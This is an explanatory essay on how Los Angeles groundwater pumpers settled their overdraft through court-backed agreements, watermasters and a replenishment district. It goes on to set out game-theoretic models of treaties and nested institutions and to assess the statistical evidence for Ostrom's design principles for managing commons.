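Ancient streams left deep beds of sand and gravel that hold water under what is now Los Angeles. Ostrom wrote her dissertation about one of these groundwater basins in the 1960s. A basin is both a cheap source of water and a natural reservoir. In 1985, pumping an acre-foot (about 1,230 cubic metres) cost around $134, while importing the same amount from northern California or the Colorado River cost $240. But if users regularly take more than the safe yield, the amount that flows back in an average year, the water level falls. Near the coast, seawater then seeps in, and if nobody stops it, the whole basin eventually becomes unusable.

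California law made the race worse, because three doctrines applied at once. Owners of land above the water had equal claims and would share any shortage. Cities and water companies, which pumped water for use elsewhere, ranked by seniority but could claim only the surplus that landowners did not need. Anyone who openly took non-surplus water for five years gained a right superior to the others. Nobody knew whether there was a surplus, because nobody knew the safe yield or how much others were pumping. A landowner who sued while there was still a surplus would lose the case, and one who waited too long might lose his right, so lawyers advised their clients to pump what they needed and defend it later.

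The Raymond Basin, an inland area that includes Pasadena, was the first of three neighbouring basins to stop the pumping race. The city of Pasadena pumped as much as the other 30 main producers combined, so it resembled the large group member in Olson's theory who gains enough from a shared good to provide it alone. From 1914 to 1923 it spread floodwater on the gravel to refill the basin, although others could pump that water too. By the 1930s it no longer wanted to subsidize them. It tried to negotiate a joint reduction in pumping, failed, and in 1937 sued the city of Alhambra and 30 other producers.

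The court asked a state agency to measure the basin. The agency's 1943 draft report put pumping at 29,400 acre-feet a year and the safe yield at 21,900. The parties now had the same facts, and they knew that if they failed to agree, a judge would decide who had to cut pumping.

Ostrom illustrated the parties' choice with rounded numbers. In her example, landowners pump 12,000 acre-feet and cities and companies pump 18,000, but only 22,000 are available. If the judge protects one side, the other must absorb the whole cut, which leaves either the landowners with 4,000 or the cities and companies with 10,000. An equal percentage cut leaves them with 8,800 and 13,200, so each side gives up its best outcome to avoid its worst. Within about six months, all but two of the 32 parties had signed an agreement of this kind. Having a single lawyer represent 16 of them helped. The judge adopted the agreement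 in December 1944, and the one party that never signed lost its appeal.

### Five hundred parties and a holdout

The West Basin was a harder case because it borders the ocean and had about 500 parties, none of them a dominant producer. When coastal wells turned salty in the early 1940s, inland producers could treat it as a local problem. Nine cities then commissioned a study from the United States Geological Survey and the county flood control district. The 1944 report found no natural barrier to the sea anywhere along the coast, so the whole basin was at risk.

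The producers formed the West Basin Water Association, which opened its minutes and technical studies to all members and sent out a weekly newsletter for years. Three producers had already gone to court in 1945, using Raymond Basin as their model. Official measurements later showed that the safe yield was 30,000 acre-feet, but pumping had reached 90,000 by 1952. Cutting pumping by two-thirds to match the safe yield would have left many suppliers unable to serve their customers.

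A committee of six lawyers and five engineers from the association looked for a smaller cut that producers could bear. The engineers judged that 25 to 30 per cent would do no serious economic harm, and the committee settled on the parties' rights as of 1949, which totalled about 63,700 acre-feet. The agreement bound no one until producers with 80 per cent of those rights had signed, so no producer would have to save water alone and all could see that the joint saving would be large enough to matter. By November 1954, holders of 82.5 per cent had signed.

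The inland city of Hawthorne refused to join the interim agreement, arguing that a city's need for water came before industry's. By 1960 it was pumping more than 2,250 acre-feet a year above its share, and the extra pumping saved it at least $100,000 over the agreement's seven years. The other parties sent envoys and even gave its mayor a seat on the association's executive committee, but Hawthorne still refused. In 1961 the court made the agreement binding on every party. Hawthorne appealed, lost, and then complied.

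The Central Basin, just inland, had about 750 well owners, who had watched all this. Its producers set up their own association in 1950 and paid private engineers to study the basin before anyone sued. They largely agreed on terms before going to court in 1962, and ten months later holders of 79 per cent of the rights had signed an interim agreement to cut pumping by 20 per cent.

| | Raymond | West | Central |
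|---|---|---|---|
| Surface area (square miles) | 40 | 170 | 277 |
| Parties or well owners | 32 | About 500 | About 750 |
| Suit filed | 1937 | 1945 | 1962 |
| Final judgment | 1944 | 1961 | 1965 |
| Estimated cost of settlement | About $300,000 | $3 million | $450,000 |
| Cost of an acre-foot with basin management, 1985 | $185 | $236 | $225 |
| Estimated cost if imported water replaced the basin, 1985 | $749 | $739 | $740 |

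### Measuring, taxing and refilling

In each of the three basins, the court appointed a watermaster to monitor and record how much everyone pumped. The state's water agency held this role at first. It checked the meters and sent every party a yearly report on all the others. It did not prosecute anyone, but any holder of rights could take a violator to court. When the Moneta Water Company pumped more than its share for a couple of years, the watermaster described its conduct over several pages of the annual report, and the company soon complied. Ostrom found very few violations in a combined 107 years of operation.

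Even after the West Basin's cuts, producers there pumped about twice the safe yield, so the basin needed replenishing. It was also linked to the neighbouring Central Basin. When West Basin producers cut back and Central Basin producers kept pumping, water began to flow inland from the West Basin to the Central. An agency covering only one basin could not have solved this problem.

Water producers helped draft a state law, passed in 1955, that let voters create a district with power to tax pumping and refill groundwater basins. West Basin producers hesitated to share a district with the larger Central Basin, which they feared would outvote them, but they joined after receiving assurances. In November 1959 voters approved the Central and West Basin Water Replenishment District by about four to one.

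The district hired very few staff. It bought imported water, which the county flood control district spread on open ground or injected through wells along the coast to form a freshwater barrier against the sea. When its only water supplier raised prices in 1966, the district arranged to buy treated wastewater from the county's sanitation agency instead. By 1987 it was paying about $8 an acre-foot for the wastewater, compared with $153 for imported water. A single agency that did everything itself would have had less bargaining power.

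Rights in the basins later became marketable, and most of Raymond Basin's smaller holders sold theirs to water companies, leaving 17 active producers by 1990. By 2003, 148 entities held rights in the Central Basin, including cities, water companies, school districts, cemeteries and golf courses. That year, in a dispute between pumpers and the replenishment district, a California appeals court ruled that empty storage space in a basin must serve the general public and is subject to management by the appropriate state agency.

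The job of watermaster has also moved closer to the users. The current Central Basin judgment, published by the Water Replenishment District (the old replenishment district, renamed), makes the district the watermaster's administrative body, alongside a Water Rights Panel whose chair represents the watermaster in court. Under the district's *West Coast Basin Amended Judgment*, several bodies now hold the office jointly in the West Basin, and the court can remove them. Torrance and the California Water Service Company, two of the three producers that sued in 1945, were among those who asked for changes there, according to the district's *California Water Service vs. City of Compton Amended Judgment* (2014). The method has also spread to other basins. The federal Bureau of Reclamation's *Los Angeles Basin Groundwater Adjudication Summary* covers court-settled rights in the Main San Gabriel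 Basin and the upper Los Angeles River area as well as in the original three basins.

### How far the pumpers governed themselves

*Dividing the Waters* (Blomquist 1992), the fullest study of these basins, follows eight southern California cases. Its publisher, Robert Hawkins, introduced it as proof that people can solve such problems without a "water czar" or a state bureaucracy. Hawkins was right about who designed the rules. The parties invented the equal percentage cut, negotiated the numbers and drafted much of the 1955 law, and no official imposed a plan on them. Most of them also helped pay for their own policing. In Raymond Basin, they covered two-thirds of the watermaster's costs, and the state paid the rest.

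But the producers did all this under threat of a court judgment that could have been worse for them. State and federal agencies supplied the measurements that ended the arguments over facts. Without the court, Hawthorne could have gone on pumping indefinitely, and other producers might have done the same. The villages and canal societies had no such power behind them day to day, and their largest federations had far fewer people than Los Angeles.

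The people who governed the basins were also few. Blomquist described the agencies he studied as responsible for the water of a metropolitan region of 15 million people, but the three basins supply only part of that region. The participants were lawyers, engineers and managers for cities, water companies, oil companies and other firms. In her Nobel lecture, Ostrom remembered seeing the same parties behave quite differently in the association's monthly meetings, in the courtroom and when they campaigned for the new district. Residents voted on the district and could vote for city councils that owned wells, but they had no direct say in the cuts.

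Shares of water also mattered more than numbers of people. Nineteen producers pumped about 85 per cent of the West Basin's water, so in principle they could have met the 80 per cent threshold without the other 480 or so. The case therefore shows a few hundred organizations, led by about twenty large ones, managing a resource for millions of people. It provides much less evidence about whether millions of individuals could do so.

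### What an upper layer adds, and what it needs from above

Adding an upper layer keeps each decision among people who can follow it. Nine heads represent 431 Philippine farmers, and about 30 syndics represent Murcia's 13,300 farms. When a farmer breaks a rule, people who know him deal with it. The upper body can then deal only with matters that involve more than one of the smaller groups, such as a shared dam or water flowing between two basins.

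Separate units can also learn from one another. The Central Basin had more well owners than the West Basin, but it settled in about a quarter of the time and at less than a sixth of the cost. Its producers copied their neighbours' agreement and avoided their delays. Their task was also easier, because their overdraft had begun later and required a smaller cut in pumping. The lawsuit that treated San Bernardino County's fifteen basins as one failed, although it had the same state law and courts behind it. This is a single comparison in a place with its own politics, but it suggests that legal backing alone was not enough.

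Higher levels of government mattered most where a group could not act alone. They gave the Philippine federation a legal identity, gave the California pumpers rights they could defend, and bound the one city that would not sign. In a chapter in Ingram and Hong, Ostrom reported Edella Schlager's finding that inshore fishers could organize if they had the right to manage their fishing grounds, and could do more if they also had the right to exclude outsiders. They did not need the right to sell. Some legal systems, particularly those based on Roman law, give users less freedom to create such rights for themselves.

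The court power that makes a settlement binding can also make it harder for outsiders to challenge. In March 2026 a California appeals court ruled on the Las Posas Valley, another groundwater basin. According to O'Melveny's *Las Posas Valley Groundwater Adjudication* (2026), a law firm's summary, opponents cannot use Proposition 218 or California's environmental review law against a management plan that a court orders and a court-appointed watermaster carries out. Proposition 218 gives voters and property owners a say over many local taxes and fees. Without these two laws, the supervising judge is the main check on the watermaster.

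## Models of cooperation in large and nested groups

Nobody has linked billions of people the way irrigators linked their canals or water producers linked their basins. Arithmetic and game theory can help predict whether it would work, but small changes in the assumptions can reverse the prediction.

### Six layers for eight billion people

Suppose everyone in the world belongs to a group of 50, and each group sends one delegate to a higher group of 50, and so on up to a single council. Eight billion people form 160 million groups, whose delegates form 3.2 million groups. The next layers have 64,000, 1,280 and 26 groups, and the delegates from those 26 groups form the council. This makes six layers and five steps of delegation. A million people would need four layers, so a population 8,000 times larger needs only two more.

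A delegate can also stop answering to the people below at any step. If each step keeps its delegate accountable with probability 0.9, all five steps in the six-layer chain do so with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59. For a million people, with three steps, the probability is 0.73. Raising the probability for the six-layer chain to 0.9 would require a probability of 0.98 at each step.

Larger groups shorten the chain of delegates, but their members know less about the delegate they choose. Groups of 400 would need only three steps, yet if the probability of accountability at each step fell to 0.8, the whole chain would hold with probability 0.51. The calculation assumes that failures are independent. The chain is weaker if corrupt delegates protect those below them, and stronger if a court can remove delegates.

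Even a chain of delegation that works perfectly only ensures that delegates carry out their groups' wishes, and each group may still wish to leave the work to the others.

### Why treaties stay small

In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, the economist Scott Barrett (1998) studied that problem among countries, which have no government above them. In the simplest version of his model, each country either cuts one unit of pollution or does nothing. Each cut costs *c* to the country making it and brings a benefit *b* to every country, including that one. Because *b* is smaller than *c*, no country cuts alone. With enough countries, all of them would be better off if everyone cut.

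In Barrett's treaty model, countries first decide whether to sign. The signatories then decide together whether to cut emissions, while each outsider decides for itself. Each cut costs the country making it *c* and gives every country a benefit of *b*. If all *k* signatories make one cut, each receives *kb*, so they cut only if *kb* is greater than *c*. Barrett showed that the stable number of signatories is the smallest whole number greater than *c*/*b*.

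Take *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 1. Then *c*/*b* is 3.33, and the stable treaty has four members.

| Signatories | Do they cut? | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.5 | 1.5 |

An outsider to a treaty of four gets 1.2. If it joined, it would get 0.5, because its own cut would cost it 1 and return only 0.3. The four members stay because if one left, the other three would stop cutting, and the one that left would get 0 instead of 0.2.

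This calculation does not depend on the number of countries in the world. With 200 countries, full cooperation would give each of them 59, or 11,800 in total. The treaty of four yields 236, or 2 per cent of that total, and most of it goes to countries outside the treaty.

Barrett regarded this as a formal proof of Olson's conjecture that only a small group can sustain full cooperation, though what counts as "small" depends on the problem. If *c* = 149 and *b* = 1, then 150 countries can all cooperate, but each gives up 149 to receive 150, so there is little to gain. When cooperation would bring large gains, the stable treaty covers only a few countries.

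In theory, countries that deal with each other repeatedly can sustain cooperation in a group of any size if they all threaten to stop cooperating forever when one cheats. Barrett objected that countries can meet again and renegotiate, and would not carry out a threat that hurt all of them. He considered a milder rule, under which a country that has cheated must make a cut alone for one period while the others make none. With four countries, each of the three punishers gets 0.3 during that period, more than the 0.2 from normal cooperation, so they carry out the punishment. With five countries, normal cooperation brings each country 0.5, which is more than punishing brings, so the four punishers would rather forgive. The cheat knows this, so the threat does not deter it.

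Barrett also worked through the case where every signatory keeps its word. This made no difference in the simple version of his model, because the problem lies with countries that never sign. Ostrom's monitors and fines deal with members who break the rules, so they would not enlarge the treaty. Her first principle would enlarge it if it could be applied. A village can keep outsiders off its pasture, but nobody can keep a country that has not signed from enjoying cleaner air. Barrett thought the threat of trade sanctions had served as a substitute for exclusion in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. He did not apply the model to Ostrom's local cases, where a national government could potentially step in. At Alanya, a Turkish fishery she studied, national legislation had given the fishers' cooperative its authority.

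Richer versions of the model have not changed the outlook much. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade*, a CESifo working paper, finds a limit of three signatories in the basic model. Adding trade in goods and fuel could raise that number significantly, but this would help only if larger treaties also brought deeper emissions cuts.

### Many small pacts instead of one treaty

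Barrett's result depends on there being only one treaty. With the same payoffs, the 200 countries could instead form 50 separate pacts of four, each of which stops cutting if a member leaves. When everyone cuts, each country gets 0.3 × 200 − 1 = 59. If one country quits, its three partners stop cutting, because each would give up 1 and get back only 0.9 from their joint cuts. The other 196 countries continue, so the quitter gets 0.3 × 196 = 58.8. Since this is slightly less than 59, each country stays in its pact.

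Dividing the countries into pacts makes each country's contribution noticeable again, because each is essential to its own pact even though it hardly matters to the world. Olson doubted that a large group could regain this.

The arrangement is fragile, though, because it depends on the three abandoned partners stopping their cuts. If they stop, each of the 196 other countries loses 0.9, so those countries would gladly pay the three to continue. A little over 0.1 to each partner would be enough. The quitter would then benefit from 199 cuts without making one, and get 59.7. An upper layer that bargained on behalf of everyone would have good reason to arrange that payment, but doing so would remove the reason for staying in a pact. To avoid this, the upper layer would need some way to make the quitter pay.

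Economists have studied how multiple coalitions form since the 1990s. Osmani and Tol noted that the standard model cannot explain a treaty with as many members as the Montreal Protocol, and pointed to work by Ray and Vohra, Yi, and Bloch that allows many coalitions. Those models use different rules for how countries form coalitions.

### Many local institutions against a global one

Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2013), in *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons*, compared small institutions with a single large one. In their game, players start with an endowment and meet in groups to avert a disaster. If enough members contribute, everyone in the group keeps what they have left. If too few do, everyone in the group loses all of it with probability *r*, the risk.

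Players follow one of three strategies. Cooperators contribute, and defectors do not. Punishers contribute and also pay a tax towards an institution that fines defectors once enough punishers support it. Punishers in one group fund a local institution, which fines the defectors in that group. The global institution fines every defector once there are enough punishers in the whole population.

The main comparison had 100 players in groups of four, an endowment of 1, a contribution of 0.1, a tax of 0.03 and a fine of 0.3. Three of the four members had to contribute. An institution needed the support of a quarter of the players, which meant one punisher in a group of four or 25 in the whole population. At a risk of 0.2, the average payoffs are:

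| Strategy | Group meets its target | Group falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Punisher | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Defector, no institution | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Defector who pays the fine | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Players copy each other instead of working out their best move. From time to time, a player compares his average payoff with that of another player chosen at random, and the better the other player is doing, the more likely the first is to copy his strategy. Players also occasionally switch strategies at random. Vasconcelos and his co-authors calculated how much time the population would spend in each mix of strategies, and used that to calculate the average share of groups that would meet their target.

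| Risk | One global institution | Local institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 per cent | 56.6 per cent |
| 0.5 | 95.3 per cent | 97.6 per cent |

Institutions matter mainly when the risk is low. A player's contribution changes the outcome only if exactly two of the other three players contribute, and in a random group the chance of that is at most about 45 per cent. At a risk of 0.2, contributing is therefore worth at most 0.09 to the player and costs 0.1. At a risk of 0.5, it can easily be worth more than it costs, and most groups succeed without an institution.

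The global institution fails at low risk because its success erodes its support. Once there are 25 punishers, they do better than the defectors, and the population moves towards full cooperation. The institution then has nobody to fine, but punishers still pay the tax, so they gradually switch to plain cooperation. When fewer than 25 punishers remain, the fines stop everywhere and defection returns.

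Local institutions lose support more gradually. In a population where everybody else contributes, a defector saves 0.1 but loses 0.3 if his group includes a punisher, so defecting leaves him worse off on average if more than a third of groups have one. By this calculation, about 13 punishers among the 100 players are enough to deter him, compared with the 25 the global institution needs.

That advantage depends on the heavy fine, which is three times the gain from defecting and so deters defectors even if they meet punishers only some of the time. If the fine were 0.12, a defector would be deterred only if he met a punisher in more than five groups out of six, which would take about 45 punishers. The global institution could still deter him with 25. The model leaves out the reputation that made Castellón's small fines work, because players meet in random groups and do not remember who cheated.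 Adding it would probably help the local institutions.

The model by Vasconcelos and his co-authors favours small groups partly because it assumes that a group that meets its target is safe even if every other group fails. This fits villages that each depend on their own dam, but not the atmosphere, where one group's cuts protect it very little if others keep polluting. Vasconcelos's team nevertheless offered the model as a guide to climate agreements, arguing that small groups could pursue modest short-term goals.

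The other assumption is that a defector cannot refuse the fine or leave the group. Countries in Barrett's model can do either, which largely explains why the two models reach opposite conclusions. Vasconcelos and his co-authors in effect assume that everyone has already joined the treaty and ask whether they will comply. They also compare many small institutions with one large one, but the small ones are not nested within a larger one. Their result therefore supports local enforcement but provides little evidence about nesting.

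Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2015) again found several sanctioning institutions more efficient than a single global one, in a study that also looked at unequal wealth. Vasconcelos, Hannam and colleagues (2019) concluded that coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods. In *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*, student volunteers played a version of the game with real contributions, and the results supported a polycentric approach over a more global one. However, both the experiment, with a few students, and the model, with 100 players, are far smaller than a population of billions.

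### Members who vote on rewards or fines

In *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* (Garrido, Santos and colleagues, 2025), each group chooses what its institution does. Some players pay a tax to support fines and others pay it to support rewards. If at least two members of a group of eight pay, the institution forms, and a majority of those who paid decides how to use the money. In a tie, half goes to each purpose.

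They compared designs by the risk at which half the groups met their target, so a lower number means that cooperation takes hold more easily:

| Design | Risk at which half the groups succeed |
|---|---|
| No institutions | 0.755 |
| Local fines only | 0.695 |
| Local rewards only | 0.675 |
| Local vote between them | 0.640 |

Voting helped because it gave the population more ways to escape general defection. Some groups escaped when the number of rewarders grew and others when the number of punishers did, and escape through rewards was more common. This is consistent with Ostrom's principle of collective choice, although in this model only those who pay for the institution can vote.

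The gains are much smaller than in the 2013 comparison, and one likely reason is a tighter limit on spending for punishment. In the earlier model, a single punisher who paid 0.03 could fine each of three defectors 0.3. Garrido and colleagues limited an institution's spending to twice what its supporters paid in. Two supporters could then fund 0.12 in fines, which is enough to deter one defector, who saves 0.1 by not contributing, but not two, who would pay only 0.06 each. The groups were also larger and needed six of their eight members to contribute. Much of the cooperation in the more optimistic model thus depends on punishers being able to impose large fines for a small payment. Turn-taking gave Ostrom's irrigators a similar advantage.

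### Penalties that grow

Modellers have also tested graduated sanctions, but they disagree about them, partly because they define the term differently. Couto, Pacheco and Santos (2020), in *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment*, returned to the collective-risk game and made the fine depend on how many members of a group defect. In groups of four that need three contributors, a lone defector pays about half the maximum fine, while two or more defectors each pay nearly all of it. They kept the average level of the fine the same as under the fixed rule so that the comparison would be fair.

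Graduated fines alone produced more cooperators but not many more punishers, so the problem of who pays for the institution remained. Graduating the tax as well brought a larger improvement. Punishers then paid almost nothing while everyone was contributing, so they had little reason to stop punishing. At low risk, this combination more than tripled the share of successful groups compared with fixed fines and fixed taxes. Small institutions again did better than a global one.

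The villages Ostrom studied raised penalties for repeat offenders, whereas the model by Couto and colleagues penalizes a first offender more heavily if others in the group are also cheating. They mainly find that an institution lasts longer if it takes few resources to maintain when nobody needs it.

Couto and colleagues also summarized two earlier models with opposite results. Iwasa and Lee (2013) found that fines which grow with the offence can maximize the group's total payoff, but their paper's title limits this claim to cases where people are heterogeneous, and their model left out the cost of punishing. In *Strict or Graduated Punishment?*, Shimao and Nakamaru (2013) placed players in a network and let them contribute any amount between nothing and everything. Stricter punishment worked better in their model. Couto and colleagues concluded that which form of punishment works better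 may depend on the particular dilemma.

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, came closer to Ostrom's version with a worked example of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each get one year in jail if both cooperate and two if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other gets three years. Harré added a penalty that rises with a player's count of past defections. Defecting saves a year whatever the other player does, so cooperation is always better once the penalty exceeds a year. If each past defection adds 0.4 years, this happens at a count of three. A single mistake brings only a small penalty, and the count can fall over time.

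The arithmetic would be the same for a billion pairs of players as for one. But Harré assumes that every defection is seen, attributed to the right person and penalized, which is difficult at that scale.

### Leakage and unequal power

A group that punishes its own members may push the harm elsewhere. In Barrett's model, countries outside the treaty pollute the same amount whatever the signatories do, but in reality a factory can move to a country without rules. Suppose that outsiders add half a unit of pollution for every unit the signatories cut. Each cut then benefits every country by 0.15 instead of 0.3. The stable treaty grows from four members to seven, but it reduces pollution by only 3.5 units, compared with 4 before.

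Leakage would hurt the local institutions in the collective-risk game more than the global one. If defectors could choose their groups, they would join those without a punisher and mostly avoid fines, whereas a global institution would cover every group. In *Governing the Global Commons with Local Institutions*, Bodnar and Salathé (2012) modelled the related case in which sanctions reach less far than the damage, and found that the reach of sanctions strongly affects whether and how people can maintain the larger commons. Local enforcement is therefore most promising where damage stays mostly local or an upper layer can cover the gaps.

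Most of these models also give every player the same strength. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) let countries differ in how much pollution harms them, in a treaty model like Barrett's, and found that stable coalitions became no larger and were very small where they existed at all. Inequality in power is harder to model than inequality in harm, because a powerful member can refuse to pay the fine or control the institution that imposes it, as Alicante's larger landowners did. In the collective-risk models, every defector in a group with enough punishers pays the fine, however rich he is.

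## Statistical tests of the principles and of group size

Unlike modellers, field researchers have to study villages as they are, powerful families included, and look for patterns across many places. By 2010 enough of them had tested Ostrom's principles this way for someone to count the results.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) gathered 91 studies published after *Governing the Commons*. Sixty discussed the principles by name, and the other 31 reported on the same features without mentioning the principles. All three authors worked at Indiana University, as Ostrom did, and she commented on their manuscript, so the review was friendly, though careful.

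### Turning case studies into numbers

The reviewers first graded each study from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive). Two people graded every study, and the reviewers used the lower grade when the two disagreed. The average grade was 3.73. The 46 detailed case studies averaged 3.85, the 28 syntheses 4.04 and the eight statistical studies 3.50. Nine abstract papers, which argued from theory, averaged only 2.33. Cox and colleagues concluded that most criticism of the principles was theoretical. The averages support this conclusion, but they count a study of one village the same as a statistical study of 95.

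In the second, more informative step, the reviewers took 77 cases from the detailed studies, each covering one or more communities that managed a single resource or a few closely related ones. They scored a case 1 if its author reported successful long-term environmental management and 0 if the author reported a clear failure, and left ambiguous outcomes blank. They split three of the principles in two, making eleven items, and scored each item 1 if the case met it and 0 if the evidence showed that it did not, leaving it blank if the author was silent or unclear. When their own impression differed from the author's, they followed the author.

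A case supports a principle if the commons had it and succeeded, or lacked it and failed. Thirty-eight cases had usable entries for accountable monitors, meaning monitors who are users or answer to them. Such monitors were present in 27 of the 29 successes and one of the nine failures. That makes 35 cases for the principle and three against, a ratio of 11.7 to 1.

The reviewers also calculated phi, which works like a correlation for yes-or-no data, with 0 meaning no association and 1 a perfect one. Phi is the product of the two supportive counts minus the product of the two unsupportive counts, divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. For accountable monitors this gives (27 × 8 − 2 × 1) / √(29 × 9 × 28 × 10), or 0.79.

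| Principle | Cases coded | Successes that had it | Failures that had it | Cases for each one against | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable monitors | 38 | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 | 11.7 | 0.79 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 22 | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 | 0.63 |
| Clear group of users | 63 | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 | 5.3 | 0.69 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 30 | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 5.0 | 0.74 |
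| Monitors of any kind | 63 | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 | 3.8 | 0.59 |
| Conflict resolution | 42 | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 | 3.2 | 0.43 |
| Collective choice | 49 | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 | 2.8 | 0.47 |
| Graduated sanctions | 36 | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 | 2.3 | 0.40 |
| Clear limits to the resource | 42 | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 | 2.2 | 0.31 |
| Right to organize | 51 | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.2 | 0.31 |
| Nested enterprises | 51 | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.0 | 0.26 |

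Two of the published effect sizes do not match the counts beside them. Recalculating from the counts gives a phi of 0.63 for rules that suit local conditions and 0.82 for proportional benefits, which would put proportional benefits slightly ahead of accountable monitors. The other nine effect sizes match.

Cox and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to calculate how often chance alone would produce results at least this lopsided. The probability was below 5 per cent for every item except nested enterprises, where it was 6.5 per cent. They tested only for differences in the principles' favour. Counting differences in either direction raises the probability to about 8.5 per cent for nested enterprises, and from 4.9 to about 7 per cent for limits to the resource. Running eleven tests also makes it more likely that at least one will give a low probability by chance. A common correction divides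 the 5 per cent threshold by eleven, and only the top five items in the table and collective choice meet that stricter threshold.

An earlier version of the review shows how much the ranking depends on coding. *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas, 2009) used 112 studies and looser rules for what counted as a case. Conflict resolution ranked first, with 44 cases for it and two against. In the version a year later, its ratio of supporting to opposing cases had dropped from 22 to 3.2. Nesting ranked last in both versions.

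### Why nesting came last

The weak result for nesting matters most for very large groups, because the case for applying the principles to them depends mainly on nesting. Nested commons did succeed more often than others, since 27 of the 40 nested commons succeeded (68 per cent), against four of the 11 that were not nested (36 per cent). But 13 of the 20 failures were also nested, so nesting did not prevent failure in commons that had other problems.

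Ostrom proposed nesting only for resources that belong to larger systems. A village that manages a self-contained forest well without an upper layer is therefore not evidence against her, but the coding counts it as such. Pooling such villages with the rest reduces the measured effect of any benefit from nesting. Suppose that where resources are connected, 80 per cent of nested commons succeed and 20 per cent of the others, while among isolated resources 60 per cent succeed with or without nesting. If connected resources make up a third of both the nested commons and the others, the overall success rates are 67 and 47 per cent, a gap of 20 points instead of 60.

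The coding also records little about what the layers did. Cox and colleagues held that nesting could mean links between user groups or links between users and a government. Almost any modern forest is overseen by a district office and a ministry, and an author who describes those offices has described layers, even if they never helped the village. Valencia's seven syndics and a distant forestry department would both score 1. A better test would compare only connected resources and record whether the upper layer settled disputes, divided the resource or did nothing.

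These data cannot show whether layers of governance make the principles work for millions of people, because all 77 cases were about communities. Cox and colleagues said they had no empirical answer to critics such as Fikret Berkes and Oran Young, who doubted that principles drawn from local cases would hold at larger scales. They found it plausible that proportional benefits, conflict resolution, nesting and participation in rule-making would still apply there. Other researchers have since tested this on five large environmental regimes.

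### Blank entries and hand-picked cases

The proportionality result, one of the strongest in the table, rests on only 22 of the 77 cases, because the other studies gave too little information about who contributed and who benefited. Even the best-documented items have data for only 63. These gaps could bias the results, because authors are more likely to describe a feature that seemed to matter. For example, an author who admires how a village shares its water will explain the shares at length, while one who visits a ruined pasture may never ask about them.

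Some of the principles are also hard to judge without knowing the outcome. Whether a rule "suits local conditions" depends partly on whether it worked. All 20 successes in the table had suitable rules, perhaps partly because researchers saw a healthy forest and inferred that its rules were suitable. The user boundary is less prone to this problem, since a village either admits outsiders or does not.

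The cases are not a random sample, and something else may produce both good institutions and good results. Singleton and Taylor, whom the review cites, thought Ostrom's successes mattered chiefly as examples of a "community of mutually vulnerable actors". On that view, people who depend on each other in many ways will find it easy both to appoint honest monitors and to avoid overusing the forest, so the monitors may deserve less of the credit. Bardhan's study of 48 irrigation communities in south India found less cooperation where farmers had closer ties to towns and markets. If such ties also weaken the principles, they could explain part of the association between the principles and success.

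The condition of a forest can also affect whether villagers guard it. Agrawal and Yadama found that forests in the Indian Himalaya were in better condition where villages had hired a guard for more months of the year. But Agrawal and Chhatre studied 95 community forests in India and found that those with guards were in worse condition. They thought villagers were hiring guards because their forests were already in trouble. This would make guards look less useful than they are, so not all the bias in these data favours Ostrom.

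### Combinations of principles

Counting the principles one at a time cannot show whether they work together. In *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) recoded 69 of the review's irrigation, fishery and forestry cases in teams of three. They counted a case as a success only if the resource was holding up and its users were free of serious conflict and mistrust, a stricter standard than the review's. Thirty-nine cases met this standard.

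The successful cases had an average of 8.7 of the eleven items, and the unsuccessful ones 4.3. Among cases with fewer than six items, 30 per cent of those in irrigation succeeded, 20 per cent of those in forestry and none in fisheries. Baggio and colleagues wrote that every case with ten or eleven items succeeded, but their breakdown by sector gives success rates of 86 per cent for irrigation and 83 per cent for forestry among cases with more than nine. Part of the gap between 8.7 and 4.3 may come from uneven reporting, since an item that nobody wrote about doesn't count toward a case's total.

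Baggio and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis to study particular combinations of principles. This method treats each case as a list of yes-or-no conditions and uses logic to find the shortest set of conditions shared by the successes and missing from the failures. It needs complete lists, which only 27 cases had. Eleven yes-or-no items can combine in 2,048 ways, so the data cover at most 27 of them. Baggio and colleagues repeated the analysis twice on all 69 cases, once treating every blank as a no and once as a yes. Several of the combinations did not appear in all three analyses.

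The importance of fit did hold up. Successful commons usually had rules that suited the place and benefits in proportion to contributions, and failures rarely had both. Graduated sanctions came next. Among irrigation and forestry cases with complete data, two combinations of principles led to success, one with everything except nesting and one with everything except collective choice. In fisheries, success required all eleven principles, but very few fisheries had complete records, and monitors' accountability was unknown for 13 of the 20.

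Which principles mattered most depended on the type of resource. In fisheries, knowing who may fish mattered more, because fish move and boats on open water are hard to watch. Monitoring mattered more for forests and canals, which stay in place. Emissions are also mobile and hard to observe, so a group trying to govern them looks more like the fishers.

The two teams read much the same publications but coded them differently. On whether the resource had clear limits, Cox and colleagues found enough evidence to code 42 of 77 cases and judged 11 to have no clear limits. Baggio's team coded all 69 of its cases and found only nine without them. The team itself asked for better coding guidelines.

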